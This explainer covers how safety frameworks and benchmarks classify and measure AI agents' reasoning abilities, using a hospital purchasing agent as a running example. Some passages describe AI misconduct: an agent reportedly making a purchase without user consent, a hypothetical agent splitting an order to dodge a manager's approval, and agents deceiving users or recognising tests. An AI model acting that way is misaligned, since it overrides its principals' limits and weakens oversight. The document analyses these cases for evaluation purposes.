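# Reasoning capabilities of AI agents as a category in safety evaluation

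## What is meant by the reasoning capabilities of an AI agent?

The reasoning capabilities of an AI agent are its abilities to analyse information, make plans, learn from experience and monitor its own work. An AI agent is a system in which an AI model pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and seeing their results. In safety evaluation, developers, governments and independent testers examine such systems for the harm they might do, and often group what they examine by type of ability. Some abilities let an agent act on the outside world, such as by running code or paying a bill. An agent uses its reasoning capabilities before it acts, to work out what to do. Singapore's government technology agency treats them as a separate class called "cognitive capabilities", and frameworks from the European Union and Google DeepMind use overlapping classes.

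### Once round the loop

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The model on its own retains nothing from one call to the next, so the software around it, called the harness (or scaffold), gives it a memory. The harness also gives the model instructions and tools, and runs the agent's steps. A tool is a function that the model can call. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, classified 177,436 publicly available tools by whether they read data, analyse it or change something outside the agent.

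A hospital might use an agent to buy its supplies. The harness puts together a text for the model containing standing instructions (keep the wards stocked, stay within the monthly budget, get a manager's signature for any order above £5,000), a list of the tools, and the latest result, a stock report showing that surgical gloves are running low. The model reads all this and writes out a next step, which is to ask two suppliers for quotes. The harness recognises the request in the model's text and sends it. When the quotes arrive, the harness adds them to the text and the model reads it again. This loop repeats until the model writes that the job is finished or the harness reaches a limit on steps or cost.

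Agent designs differ in how much deliberation they include in each turn. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers et al., 2023) divides a turn into a planning stage and an execution stage. During planning, the agent proposes one or more steps, evaluates each, and either selects one or rejects them all and proposes again. It then executes the chosen step and uses the result in the next turn. In ReAct, an early agent design, the model writes a single passage of reasoning and then acts, without comparing alternatives.

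### The four abilities

Information analysis is the ability to pick out relevant information and draw correct conclusions from it. Suppose the hospital needs 60,000 gloves. The first supplier charges £5.20 for a box of 100, plus £90 for delivery. The second charges £9.80 for a box of 200 and delivers free. The second supplier is cheaper for the whole order, at £2,940 compared with £3,210. An agent will find this if it converts both quotes to the same quantity, but it will choose the first supplier if it only compares the prices per box.

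Planning is the ability to work out a sequence of steps that leads to a goal within given limits, and to revise it when circumstances change. The hospital also needs syringes for £3,500 and dialysis filters for £5,200, but this month's budget has only £10,000 left, £1,640 too little for these and the gloves. The current filters will run out in nine days, and new ones take seven to arrive. The current gloves will last six weeks, and a new budget opens in two. A good plan is therefore to ask for the manager's signature on the filter order today, order the syringes this week and leave the gloves until next month.

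Learning from experience is the ability to do better later because of what happened earlier. When the second supplier delivers late twice, the agent writes a note to allow that supplier five extra days, and its next schedule does so. The language model has not changed. The improvement lies in a file that the harness keeps and shows to the model again, so the agent must both write a useful note and consult it later. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for comparing AI systems with people, separates the two, classing a failure to take in new knowledge as a failure of learning and the later loss of that knowledge as a failure of memory.

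Self-monitoring is the ability to track the quality of one's own work, notice errors and doubts, and act on them. Before sending the glove order, the agent rereads it and notices that it lists 600 boxes. That number is right for the first supplier's smaller boxes but twice what the hospital needs from the second supplier, so the agent corrects it to 300. Self-monitoring also includes recognizing the limits of one's knowledge, so an agent should notice when it cannot tell whether a filter fits the hospital's dialysis machines. Burnell and colleagues use the psychologists' term, metacognition, which they define to include both estimating how likely an answer is to be right and correcting errors.

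This grouping of four abilities follows *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), which introduced the Singapore framework. Here "reasoning" covers all four abilities, but the word also has narrower uses that can cause confusion. Burnell and colleagues use it to mean drawing valid conclusions, which is one part of information analysis, and Sumers and colleagues use it to mean any work the model does on the information in front of it.

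All four definitions are functional, meaning that they concern what a system accomplishes, whatever the mechanism. Burnell and colleagues apply the same principle to their whole framework. An agent that reliably finds the cheaper gloves has the ability to analyse quotes, whether its model works through the arithmetic in words, calls a calculator or uses a process nobody has yet described. Having this ability does not show whether the agent is conscious, or whether it understands its task as a purchasing officer would. Khoo and colleagues put the word "thinking" in quotation marks when they define the class.

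Judging reasoning only by results is harder than it looks. Burnell and colleagues themselves remark that automatic pattern matching would not usually count as reasoning, which is a claim about mechanism. A tester who looks only at results can still investigate the difference indirectly by changing the task. If the agent compares quotes correctly only when they are in a familiar layout, its ability is narrower than a run of correct answers would suggest.

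### Internal steps and external actions

Sumers and colleagues classify an agent's actions as external or internal by what they interact with. External actions interact with a physical environment, a person or another agent, or a digital environment such as a website. Internal actions interact only with the agent's own memory. Sending an order is external because it changes the hospital's storeroom, while comparing quotes and drawing up a schedule are internal. There are three kinds of internal action: retrieval reads from long-term memory, reasoning works on the information available during the current turn, and learning writes to long-term memory.

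In the hospital example, looking up the note on late deliveries is retrieval, comparing the quotes is reasoning, and writing a new note is learning. Placing the order is an external action, and so is requesting a quote, which is harmless but still reaches a supplier. Planning uses retrieval and reasoning together to choose what to do next, so this scheme doesn't treat it as a separate action. When the agent checks its own draft before sending it, that is also reasoning.

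The boundary between an agent and its surroundings is less obvious for software than for a person or a robot. Sumers and colleagues propose control as one test. An online encyclopedia is external because other people can change it at any time, while an offline copy that only the agent can write to counts as internal memory. By that test, the purchasing agent's file of delivery notes is internal and the stock database that nurses update through the day is external, even if both are on the same server.

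Internal steps can still do damage. A mistaken note about a supplier will distort every later schedule that relies on it, and Sumers and colleagues consider it much riskier for an agent to rewrite its own code than to add to its record of events. But the division between internal steps and external actions does determine where harm to others can first occur. Stein points out that an agent with only reasoning tools can deceive its user but cannot itself act on the world. A bad internal step can cause any other harm only through an external action, which the harness can block or hold for approval.

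### Capability, propensity and affordance

A capability is what a system can do when it tries and is properly equipped. A purchasing agent has the capability to find the cheapest supplier if it reliably does so when given all the quotes and a clear request. A single failure or lucky choice is not enough to show whether it has the capability.

A propensity is what a system tends to do when it has the choice. Two agents may be equally able to check an order before sending it, but one may check every time while the other checks only when instructed to. They have the same capability for self-monitoring but different propensities, and that difference may matter more to the hospital than any gap in skill.

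Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the contrast a mathematical form. For capabilities they use a standard model from educational testing, in which the probability of success at a task is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task and a sets how sharply the odds change around that difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, P is one half. With a = 1, an ability two units above the difficulty brings it to about 88%. More ability never lowers the chance of success.

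Propensities differ in that a system can have too much of one as well as too little. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore multiply two such curves, one rising at a lower limit and one falling at an upper limit, and rescale the product so that it peaks at 1 midway between the limits. They illustrate this with a choice between a certain $10, an even chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A reckless system takes the third and an over-cautious one takes the first, and both do worse on average than a system that takes the second. Similarly, the purchasing agent wastes the budget if it is too ready to spend, and gets the filters late if it asks a manager about every box of gloves.

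To test the model, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues pushed six families of language models towards one end or the other of four tendencies, including risk aversion and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. Measures of capability and propensity together predicted performance better than either did alone. They measured propensity with easy multiple-choice questions, so that a wrong answer would reflect a tendency rather than a lack of skill. The result is therefore good support for treating capability and propensity as separate, but only indirect evidence about agents that work through long tasks.

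An affordance is something the system's surroundings allow it to do. The purchasing agent's affordances include its access to the ordering system and its permission to place orders of up to £5,000 without a signature. If the hospital withdraws that permission, the agent can still plan as well as before but can no longer buy anything by itself. Khoo and colleagues use "capability" differently, for the actions an agent can carry out with the tools it has. They count making a payment as a capability, while under the definitions above it combines an ability and an affordance.

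*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase without the user's consent, after the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. OpenAI had trained the agent to ask before any irreversible step. Operator was able to complete a purchase, and its surroundings allowed it to. We cannot tell from a single incident whether it went ahead because of a tendency to finish the job or because it lost track of the instruction, which would be a lapse in self-monitoring.

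Because an agent's parts work together, evaluators have reason to test the whole system and not the model alone. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models running as chatbots, so a model that is safe as a chatbot may be unsafe as an agent. Burnell and colleagues also favour testing the whole system, but they concede that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on the harness around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

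A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. One might consist of 200 past purchasing decisions for which the best choice is known. A score is the result under that rule, such as the share of the 200 decisions that the agent got right. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a risk framework requires further assessment or safeguards. The meaning of a score depends on where the system will be used. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of skill at classification, which has a different significance in healthcare than in recommending entertainment.

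### Why evaluators single out these abilities

The ability to plan can serve many kinds of harm as well as legitimate work, whereas detailed knowledge of how to culture a pathogen points towards one kind of harm. To fit three orders into one budget, the hospital's purchasing agent has to work out which step must come first, what each will cost and what to do if one fails. Someone organising a fraud or a break-in to a computer network has to do the same. An agent that can schedule orders around a spending limit can also split the £5,200 filter order into two of £2,600 to avoid needing the manager's signature. Analysis is just as versatile, since the close reading that catches a misleading quote can also find a flaw in a piece of software. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, observe that in cybersecurity and biosecurity the capabilities that help defenders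 may also speed up attackers.

Stein sorts the risks from agents into misuse by criminals, misaligned behaviour, mistakes, and structural effects that arise when very many agents act at once. According to Stein, three things amplify all of these risks: an agent's capacity to break a large goal into parts and adapt its plan over time, its freedom from supervision, and the range of actions open to it. Tools that change something outside the agent widen that range without changing the agent's internal abilities. Stein estimates from downloads that such tools rose from 27% of tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

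Reasoning capabilities are worth testing because they are general, but that generality also limits what a test can reveal. The purchasing agent is useful mostly because it plans well, and better self-monitoring should prevent some harm. An evaluator therefore cannot infer from a high score which harm to expect, or whether to expect any. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) accordingly calls for assessing both a system's potentially dangerous capabilities and its propensity to use them.

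The relative importance of capabilities and propensities may shift as agents improve. The paper *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that propensities will matter more as limits on capability stop preventing dangerous behaviour. An agent that cannot keep track of a spending limit across orders will not deliberately evade it. Once the agent is able to evade the limit, the hospital has to rely on the agent's tendency to respect it, and on an ordering system that would detect an order for filters split in two to stay under the limit.

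## How do published frameworks classify these capabilities?

Four published frameworks cover abilities like those of the hospital's purchasing agent, but they classify different things. Singapore's framework sorts what a deployed system can do, so that an organisation can decide which safeguards the system needs. A US taxonomy sorts the tools that agents use. The European Union's code lists features of a model that might make it dangerous, and Google DeepMind's framework sets out human mental abilities as a standard for AI systems. All four include planning, but they place the other abilities in different categories, and some leave them out.

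### Singapore's list for deployed systems

The Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework comes from GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency. Khoo and colleagues describe an agentic system by its components (the language model, instructions, tools and memory), its design and its capabilities. Design covers how several agents fit together, what each may access and how the organisation monitors them. ARC is separate from the framework for companies that the country's digital ministry, MDDI, announced in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which a different agency wrote.

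Capabilities fall into three classes. Interaction capabilities let a system exchange information with people and other systems, for example by making payments, searching the internet or operating a computer by mouse and keyboard. Operational capabilities let it run code and manage files, data and computer systems. Cognitive capabilities are the system's internal skills, namely "how it analyses information, forms plans, learns from experience, and monitors its own performance".

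That definition covers all four reasoning capabilities. Yet the December 2025 paper lists only three specific capabilities beneath it:

- Planning and goal management is turning a broad instruction into a detailed series of tasks, ranking them by importance and by which depends on which, watching how well the plan works and adjusting it.
- Agent delegation is giving parts of a task to other agents, with clear instructions, and following up on their performance.
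- Tool use is weighing up the available tools and choosing the best one for each part of the task.

The purchasing agent's schedule for gloves, syringes and filters clearly belongs under planning and goal management. The list has no entry for comparing the two glove quotes or for learning that a supplier delivers late. It partly covers self-monitoring, since an agent that watches and adjusts its own plan is monitoring itself. But it doesn't cover rereading an order and noticing the wrong number of boxes, or recognising that one cannot tell whether a filter fits.

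The list previously had a fourth cognitive entry, "Reasoning & Problem-Solving", which appeared in GovTech Singapore's *Capabilities*, a 2025 page of the framework's website. It covered breaking down a complex request, making inferences and drawing conclusions from the available information. In GovTech's example, an agent handles a customer's complaint by identifying the core issue, considering possible causes and proposing a solution that fits company policy. This is close to information analysis as defined earlier. The 2025 page also had a broader entry for tool use, which required the agent to check completed work and ask for corrections if it was unsatisfactory.

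The December paper omits both passages, so the list lost its entry for analysis and its plainest mention of checking work. A later version of the website, GovTech Singapore's *Elements of agentic systems*, keeps the paper's three entries. It expands tool use to include deciding whether a tool is necessary and what order to use several tools in, but it restores neither passage. None of the three versions has an entry for learning from experience.

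The framework's components cover some of what its capability list omits. Khoo and colleagues call the language model the agent's "central reasoning engine" and say that memory lets an agent learn from past interactions. GovTech may have dropped the entry for reasoning because the list is meant to separate riskier systems from safer ones, and every system in the framework has a language model. That doesn't fully explain the choice, because planning stayed on the list and is nearly as common. Khoo and colleagues work through two invented systems and give both the ability to plan. The explanation also fits learning poorly, because a memory file only makes learning possible, and some agents may save more useful notes in it than others.

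The change also moved some risks. GovTech Singapore's *Capability Risks*, another 2025 page, listed two risks under reasoning: an agent might become ineffective or unsafe by overthinking, and it might deceive people in pursuit of other goals. The paper's risk register instead lists weak reasoning and misaligned behaviour under the language model.

A deeper problem is that the paper's general definition of a capability, as an action that a system can execute by itself with its tools and resources, doesn't fit planning well. When the purchasing agent has worked out a schedule, it has not yet acted on a tool or a resource. Counting internal steps as actions, as Sumers and colleagues do, could solve this. But they also count learning as an internal action, so adopting their view would make it harder to justify leaving learning off the ARC list.

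The entry for tool use has the same problem. Of the two invented systems, Researcher searches the web and writes reports, and Vibe Coder builds simple web applications for people who cannot program. Khoo and colleagues credit only Vibe Coder with tool use, because Researcher has just a search tool and so has no choice to make. By this rule, the same language model would gain a cognitive capability when a developer connected a second tool. The rule is a sensible guide to what could go wrong, since an agent with one tool cannot pick the wrong one. But it is misleading as a description of ability, because adding a second tool changes the agent's affordances without improving its skill at choosing between tools.

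ARC entries also record only whether a system has a capability, not how good that capability is. Khoo and colleagues suggest that developers declare their system's capabilities on a simple form or checklist, which a central team then verifies. An organisation can learn from such a form that its purchasing agent makes plans, but it needs a test, which ARC does not supply, to find out whether the plans are any good.

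### Tools that help a model reason

In August 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which grew out of a workshop with about 140 experts on how to classify agents' tools. The participants proposed seven approaches, including sorting tools by the harm they could do, by how reliably a model can use them and by how easily people can observe their effects. NIST worked out two taxonomies in detail. One combines a tool's permissions with its environment, ranging from reading a trusted database to making changes on the open internet. The other sorts tools by what they enable a model to do, with classes for perception, reasoning and action.

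Perception tools let a model get information about its environment, for example through a database or a search engine. Action tools affect the environment directly, and range from website logins to robotic arms. Reasoning tools come in three types. Planning tools break a task into parts or find a path. Analysis tools include calculators, simulations and scratchpads, where a model can write out its working. Resource management tools consist of memory and "self-management", which NIST does not explain.

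The taxonomy looks like ARC's, but it classifies tools rather than how well the model itself reasons. NIST describes reasoning tools as ways for a model to reason "beyond inference", where inference means the ordinary running of the model to produce text. The purchasing agent's model uses a reasoning tool if it calls a calculator to work out that the second supplier's gloves cost £2,940, but not if it does the sum in its own text. Its ability to compare quotes is the same either way. The taxonomy has no class for the model's choice between these two methods, because it covers only tools.

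The classification of delegation depends on which part of it is being classified. ARC treats delegation as a cognitive capability because deciding who should do what takes thought. NIST classifies interaction with other agents as action because a second agent may itself affect the outside world.

Stein, at the UK AI Security Institute, applied NIST's three classes to the 177,436 public tools mentioned earlier. Developers had published them for the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did the sorting, with these results:

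| Class of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Reasoning tools are about one in seven of the tools available but only one in thirty of those that people download. Stein's examples include a tool for thinking through biomedical research questions and another that audits websites for accessibility.

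The 3.3% does not measure how much agents reason. Stein points out that an agent's ability to break down a goal and adapt its plans depends on the underlying model, how much text the model can take in at once and the memory system, not on the agent's tools. The trend over time is just as ambiguous. Perception and reasoning tools made up most downloads in the months after the protocol appeared in November 2024, and action tools overtook them later. Agents may have come to reason less, but it is at least as likely that better models needed less outside help with reasoning, in which case the share of reasoning tools would fall while the ability rose.

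The download figures are also a rough guide to use. Tools come in packages called servers, and Stein could match only 3,854 of 19,388 servers to download data. Each download is an installation, which Stein had to count as one use of every tool in the server. If a server holds nine tools for editing files and one for planning, each installation adds nine action downloads and one reasoning download, even if the agent calls only the planning tool. The data exclude tools that companies build for their own use, and Stein cautions that they may mostly show what developers are trying out.

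Fourteen people each labelled 100 tools, and they agreed with Claude's choice among the three classes 81% of the time. That is respectable for a task with fuzzy boundaries, but the figures for a class as small as reasoning are still less certain than their decimal places make them look.

### Capabilities as sources of risk

The EU's list starts from possible harm. The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, and additional safety and security duties on providers of the most advanced models. According to *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025), independent experts prepared the code as a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply. Its signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter.

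In Appendix 1.3.1 of that chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, list 14 model capabilities as potential sources of systemic risk, meaning serious harm that could spread widely through society or the European market. Providers consult the list when they work out which risks a model might pose. Five of its items concern reasoning or the use of tools:

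- Item 5 is the capability to operate autonomously.
- Item 6 is the capability to "adaptively learn new tasks".
- Item 7 is "long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising".
- Item 8 is "self-reasoning", with the examples of a model reasoning about itself, its implementation or its environment, and knowing whether someone is evaluating it.
- Item 13 is the capability to use tools, including "computer use", which covers working with hardware, software and user interfaces outside the model.

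These items appear in a single list with cyber-attack skills, weapons-related capabilities, manipulation and the control of physical systems, without a heading such as "cognitive" to group them. They also differ in detail from the four abilities. Item 7 covers only long-term planning, and it includes forecasting, which is as much analysis as planning. Item 6 is about new tasks, so it is unclear whether it covers an agent that does a familiar task better the third time because it remembers who delivered late.

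The list of capabilities has no item for analysing information, perhaps because nearly everything else on the list requires it. It has no item for checking one's own work either. Samwald and colleagues put failures of checking in a separate list of propensities, which includes "lack of performance reliability" and the tendency to "hallucinate", or present false statements as fact. But an agent may miss a mistake because it is unable to find it or because it tends not to check, and listing these failures as propensities obscures the difference. Samwald and colleagues describe their lists as non-exhaustive, however, so a provider cannot take a missing item as evidence that an ability is harmless.

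The code separates tool use from tool access more clearly than ARC does. It lists using tools as a capability, in item 13, and puts access to tools in a separate list of the model's affordances. Similarly, it classifies operating autonomously as a capability and the level of human oversight as an affordance.

### Human faculties as a template

Burnell and colleagues built Google DeepMind's framework from research on the human mind, and published it in March 2026. It divides intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic:

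- perception, or taking in information from the environment
- generation, or producing outputs such as text, speech and movements
- attention, or focusing on what matters
- learning, or acquiring knowledge and skills
- memory, or storing information and retrieving it
- reasoning, or drawing valid conclusions
- metacognition, or knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own thought
- executive functions, which keep behaviour directed towards a goal

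The remaining two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that draw on several basic faculties at once.

These divisions are much finer than ARC's. To compare the glove quotes, the purchasing agent must read them (perception), ignore the sales talk (attention) and convert the prices to the same quantity (reasoning). Planning is an executive function, as are setting goals, suppressing habitual responses and switching between tasks. Learning has six types, including learning from the consequences of one's actions and by watching others.

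Of the four frameworks, the one by Burnell and colleagues covers self-monitoring most fully. It does so under metacognition, which it splits into knowledge, monitoring and control. An agent that knows it is a poor judge of dialysis equipment has metacognitive knowledge. Noticing that an order for 600 boxes is wrong is monitoring, and correcting it to 300 is control. The split is useful because an agent can succeed at one and fail at another, for instance by noticing the error but sending the order anyway.

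Burnell and colleagues call the DeepMind taxonomy a starting point and expect AI systems to develop capabilities that do not fit neatly into it. The taxonomy is not meant to identify dangers, and it classifies deception and persuasion as social skills, with a note that they could be harmful in some contexts. The EU's code, by contrast, lists manipulation, persuasion and deception as a possible source of systemic risk. The taxonomy has no entry called delegation, which ARC treats as a separate capability. The closest entry is cooperation, another social skill.

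### One ability, several places

The table adds information analysis to the abilities on which the frameworks differ most.

| Ability | ARC (Khoo and colleagues) | US tool taxonomy (NIST) | EU code (Samwald and colleagues) | DeepMind (Burnell and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information analysis | In the definition of cognitive capabilities, but no entry | Analysis tools, under reasoning | No item | Mainly reasoning, with perception and attention |
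| Planning | Cognitive: planning and goal management | Planning tools, under reasoning | Item 7, long-horizon planning | Executive functions |
| Learning from experience | In the definition, but no entry; memory is a component | Memory tools, under reasoning | Item 6, learning new tasks | Learning, with memory separate |
| Self-monitoring | Partly in planning and goal management | "Self-management" tools, under reasoning | No item for checking work; item 8 covers self-knowledge | Metacognition |
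| Tool choice | Cognitive: tool use | Not classified | Part of item 13, tool use | Tool use is under generation, which excludes deciding what to do |

Only planning has a clear place in every column. Its entries are still not equivalent, because a planning tool can help an agent whose model plans badly.

The frameworks differ most in how they classify tool choice, but the difference is easy to miss because they share the term "tool use". In DeepMind's framework, Burnell and colleagues put tool use under action generation, along with moving a robot's limbs and pressing keys. Action generation covers how well a system executes an action, but not the reasoning and planning about which action to attempt. In ARC's framework, Khoo and colleagues use "tool use" to mean that choice. Suppose the purchasing agent needs to know which filters fit the dialysis machines. The hospital's equipment records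 hold the answer, but the agent searches a supplier's website instead and fills in the search form correctly. It has failed at tool use by ARC's definition and succeeded by DeepMind's. Item 13 of the EU's code covers both the choice and the execution. A claim that an agent is "good at tool use" therefore means little without knowing whether the test measured choice, execution or both.

Self-reasoning, in the EU's classification, concerns what an agent is and what situation it is in, while self-monitoring concerns the quality of its work, such as whether an order is right. The two are easy to confuse because both involve an agent examining itself. Suppose the purchasing agent notices that the stock figures reset every morning and that no invoice ever arrives, and concludes that the hospital is a simulation. It has reasoned about its situation, but its orders are no more accurate than before.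 Another agent might check every order carefully and never suspect a test.

Metacognition and self-reasoning overlap, because an agent's knowledge of its own limits is knowledge about itself and also tells it when to ask for help. Burnell and colleagues include such knowledge in metacognition, although they have no entry for recognising a test. But the two abilities affect safety differently. Samwald and colleagues list self-reasoning among the possible sources of a loss of human control, while an agent that catches its own errors will usually do less damage. If an evaluator combined the two in one score for "self-awareness", a high score could mean that the agent catches its own mistakes or that it can tell when someone is testing it.

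## How is an agent's analysis of information measured?

Analysing information involves finding it, reading it correctly, weighing it and drawing a conclusion. Suppose the hospital asks its purchasing agent whether it could switch to a cheaper brand of dialysis filter. The agent finds the supplier's brochure, the hospital's equipment records and a safety notice from the manufacturer. It reads in the brochure that the filters fit every machine, and in the notice that they can leak in machines built before 2019. The agent weighs the two documents and trusts the notice, because a manufacturer has little reason to invent a fault. Six of the hospital's ten machines date from 2016, so the agent concludes that the hospital can switch filters on only four.

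Testers usually score only the final output, which makes it hard to tell where a poor analysis went wrong. They use questions with one checkable answer, written reports, and forecasts of real events, and each shows a different part of the agent's work.

### Questions with one checkable answer

BrowseComp is a widely used set of questions whose short answers are hard to find on the open web. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) notes that many of the questions describe their target indirectly. A question in this style might ask for a filter manufacturer that was founded by a watchmaker, later moved into a former brewery and recalled a product in 2014. No single page is likely to mention all three facts, so the agent has to follow each clue and combine the results. GAIA, a benchmark from 2023, covers a wider mix of reasoning, web browsing and tool use. In *BrowseMaster*'s (2025) tests,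 a second language model marks the answers on both benchmarks, and the score is the share that are correct.

These questions mainly test whether an agent can find information. Once it has the right pages, it has little left to analyze, because only one answer fits all the clues. But a wrong answer could mean that the agent never found the right page or that it misread it. BrowseComp-Plus replaces the live web with a fixed collection of documents, which, according to *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), separates reasoning from retrieval. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* introduces a larger version with tens of millions of Wikipedia documents. This version gives credit only if the search system retrieves the page that supports the answer, so an agent that answers from memory fails. This rule has become more useful as BrowseComp's answers have leaked into papers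 and logs.

### Expert calculation and faulty answer keys

Questions with checkable answers can also test how well an agent draws conclusions, if the answers take real work to reach. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. Contributors often altered a calculation from one of their recent papers, for example by moving a black-hole problem from five dimensions to four. To solve such a problem, an agent must find or recall the original work, understand the method and adapt it. Because the same formula can be written in many equivalent forms, Chandra and colleagues asked for numerical answers that an agent could not easily guess.

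With web search, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems for an average of under $3 per problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34, while two models with publicly available weights, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM 5.3, solved 27 and 21. Each agent attempted the set only once, so a gap of a few problems may be due to chance. Without web search, Astra and Opus each solved 46, which suggests that they have memorised much of the physics literature.

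Chandra and colleagues traced some of the agents' mistakes to a particular step. On one problem, Opus found a relevant paper but gave it too much weight, using the paper's starting values instead of the ones specified in the question. It did not make this mistake without web access. On the black-hole problem, Gemini and GLM found the right paper but used its five-dimensional formulas without adapting them.

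At first, Astra seemed to have failed several more problems. When Chandra and colleagues consulted the experts again, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and each corrected solution agreed with Astra's. Grading against the original solutions would have counted the experts' mistakes against the agent.

Errors in the answer key become a bigger problem as agents improve. Suppose a key is wrong on five of 100 problems and an agent is wrong only on two others. The agent will score 93, and five of its seven apparent mistakes will be errors in the key. Checking each disagreement, as Chandra and colleagues did, largely solves this, but it cannot reveal an error that the expert and the agent share.

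Automatic marking can distort scores even more than a faulty answer key. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) re-examines 100 questions from PHYBench, a benchmark that ranges from school physics to Olympiad problems. A model had up to five attempts at each question, and the marking program rejected all its answers to 56 of them. Experts attributed 13 of these rejections to errors in the benchmark, 40 to the marking program and only three to the model. After they removed the 13 faulty questions and corrected the marking, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 26.5% to 90.2%.

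### Written reports

The hospital's question about filters needs a report rather than a one-word answer. Several companies offer "deep research" agents that search the web and write such reports with citations. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes DeepResearch Bench, which tests these agents on 100 expert-designed tasks across 22 fields and scores quality and citations separately. To score quality, a language model compares each report with a reference report on comprehensiveness, insight, readability and how well it follows the instructions.

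According to *FS-Researcher* (2026), a model checks citations by listing each statement in the report with the web page it cites, removing duplicates, fetching each page and deciding whether it supports the statement. Citation accuracy is the share of these pairs in which the page supports the statement.

The quality score depends heavily on the reference report. Following the benchmark's recommended set-up, *FS-Researcher* uses reports by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research as references and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. A high score therefore shows that Gemini rated the report highly relative to Gemini's own, and an expert might rate it differently.

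DeepResearch Bench II is a stronger test of analysis because it grades reports against a rubric, a list of specific requirements. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes 9,430 requirements, which the benchmark's developers drew from investigative articles by experts and refined with more than 400 hours of expert review. A report meets a requirement only if it contains the necessary fact or inference, so the judge looks for a particular conclusion instead of rating "insight" in general. However, a report may get no credit for a good point that is missing from the expert's article.

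Suppose two agents write reports on the dialysis filters. The rubric has ten required findings, including the leak in older machines and the age of the hospital's machines. Each report contains 20 cited statements.

| | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Statements that the cited page supports | 19 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Citation accuracy | 95% | 55% |
| Required findings present | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
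| Coverage of the rubric | 40% | 90% |

Report A gives accurate, well-cited details of prices and materials but misses the safety notice and the age of the machines. Report B includes both and reaches the right conclusion, but nine of its citations fail, including one that links to the manufacturer's home page instead of the notice. A manager who relied on Report A might buy filters that leak, while a manager with Report B would have to search for the evidence again before trusting the report.

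Combining the two counts can hide this difference. *ICBCBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial research, gives 80% of the marks to an expert rubric, 10% to whether the citations hold up and 10% to the quality of the sources. If both filter reports scored 80 for their sources, the totals would be:

- Report A: 0.8 × 40 + 0.1 × 95 + 0.1 × 80 = 49.5
- Report B: 0.8 × 90 + 0.1 × 55 + 0.1 × 80 = 85.5

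Report B would still score 80 even if all its citations failed the check. Developers can also omit citation scores from their results, as the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* does for DeepResearch Bench.

Accurate citations do not show that an agent weighed its sources well. If a report cites a brochure for the claim that certain filters fit every machine, it passes a citation check because the brochure supports that claim. The rubric in *LifeSearch* (2026) has about 20 requirements per task, including that claims come from the required source and period, and it assesses reasoning separately. *DRBench Pro* (2026) links its requirements in a tree of knowledge and scores breadth and depth, so it can distinguish a report that covers every topic briefly from one that examines a few in detail. But rubric writers can only test how an agent handles conflicting sources if they know about the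 conflict.

### Forecasts

When an agent makes a forecast, nobody knows the answer yet, so the agent cannot have seen it in leaked test data. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a continuously updated benchmark that uses only questions still open when forecasters submit their answers. Half of the questions come from data such as share prices, and half come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, where people estimate or bet on how likely events are.

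The basic measure of a forecast is its Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the purchasing agent gives an 80% chance that a delivery will be late, it scores 0.04 if the delivery is late and 0.64 if it is on time, so lower is better. ForecastBench converts the average, B, into an index:

index = 100 × (1 − √B)

Epoch AI explains that a score of 100 on this index is perfect and 50 is equivalent to uninformed guessing. An agent that always answers 50% has an average Brier score of 0.25, which converts to an index score of 50.

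ForecastBench first adjusts B for question difficulty. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's published data, explains the adjustment for market questions. ForecastBench takes the forecaster's Brier score, subtracts the market price's score on the same questions, and adds the price's average score across all market questions. For superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, the adjusted score in August 2026 was 0.0830 − 0.1003 + 0.0769 = 0.0596, which gives an index of about 75.6. In April the index was 80.3. Their forecasts had not changed, but the price's average score had risen, so scores from different months are not directly comparable.

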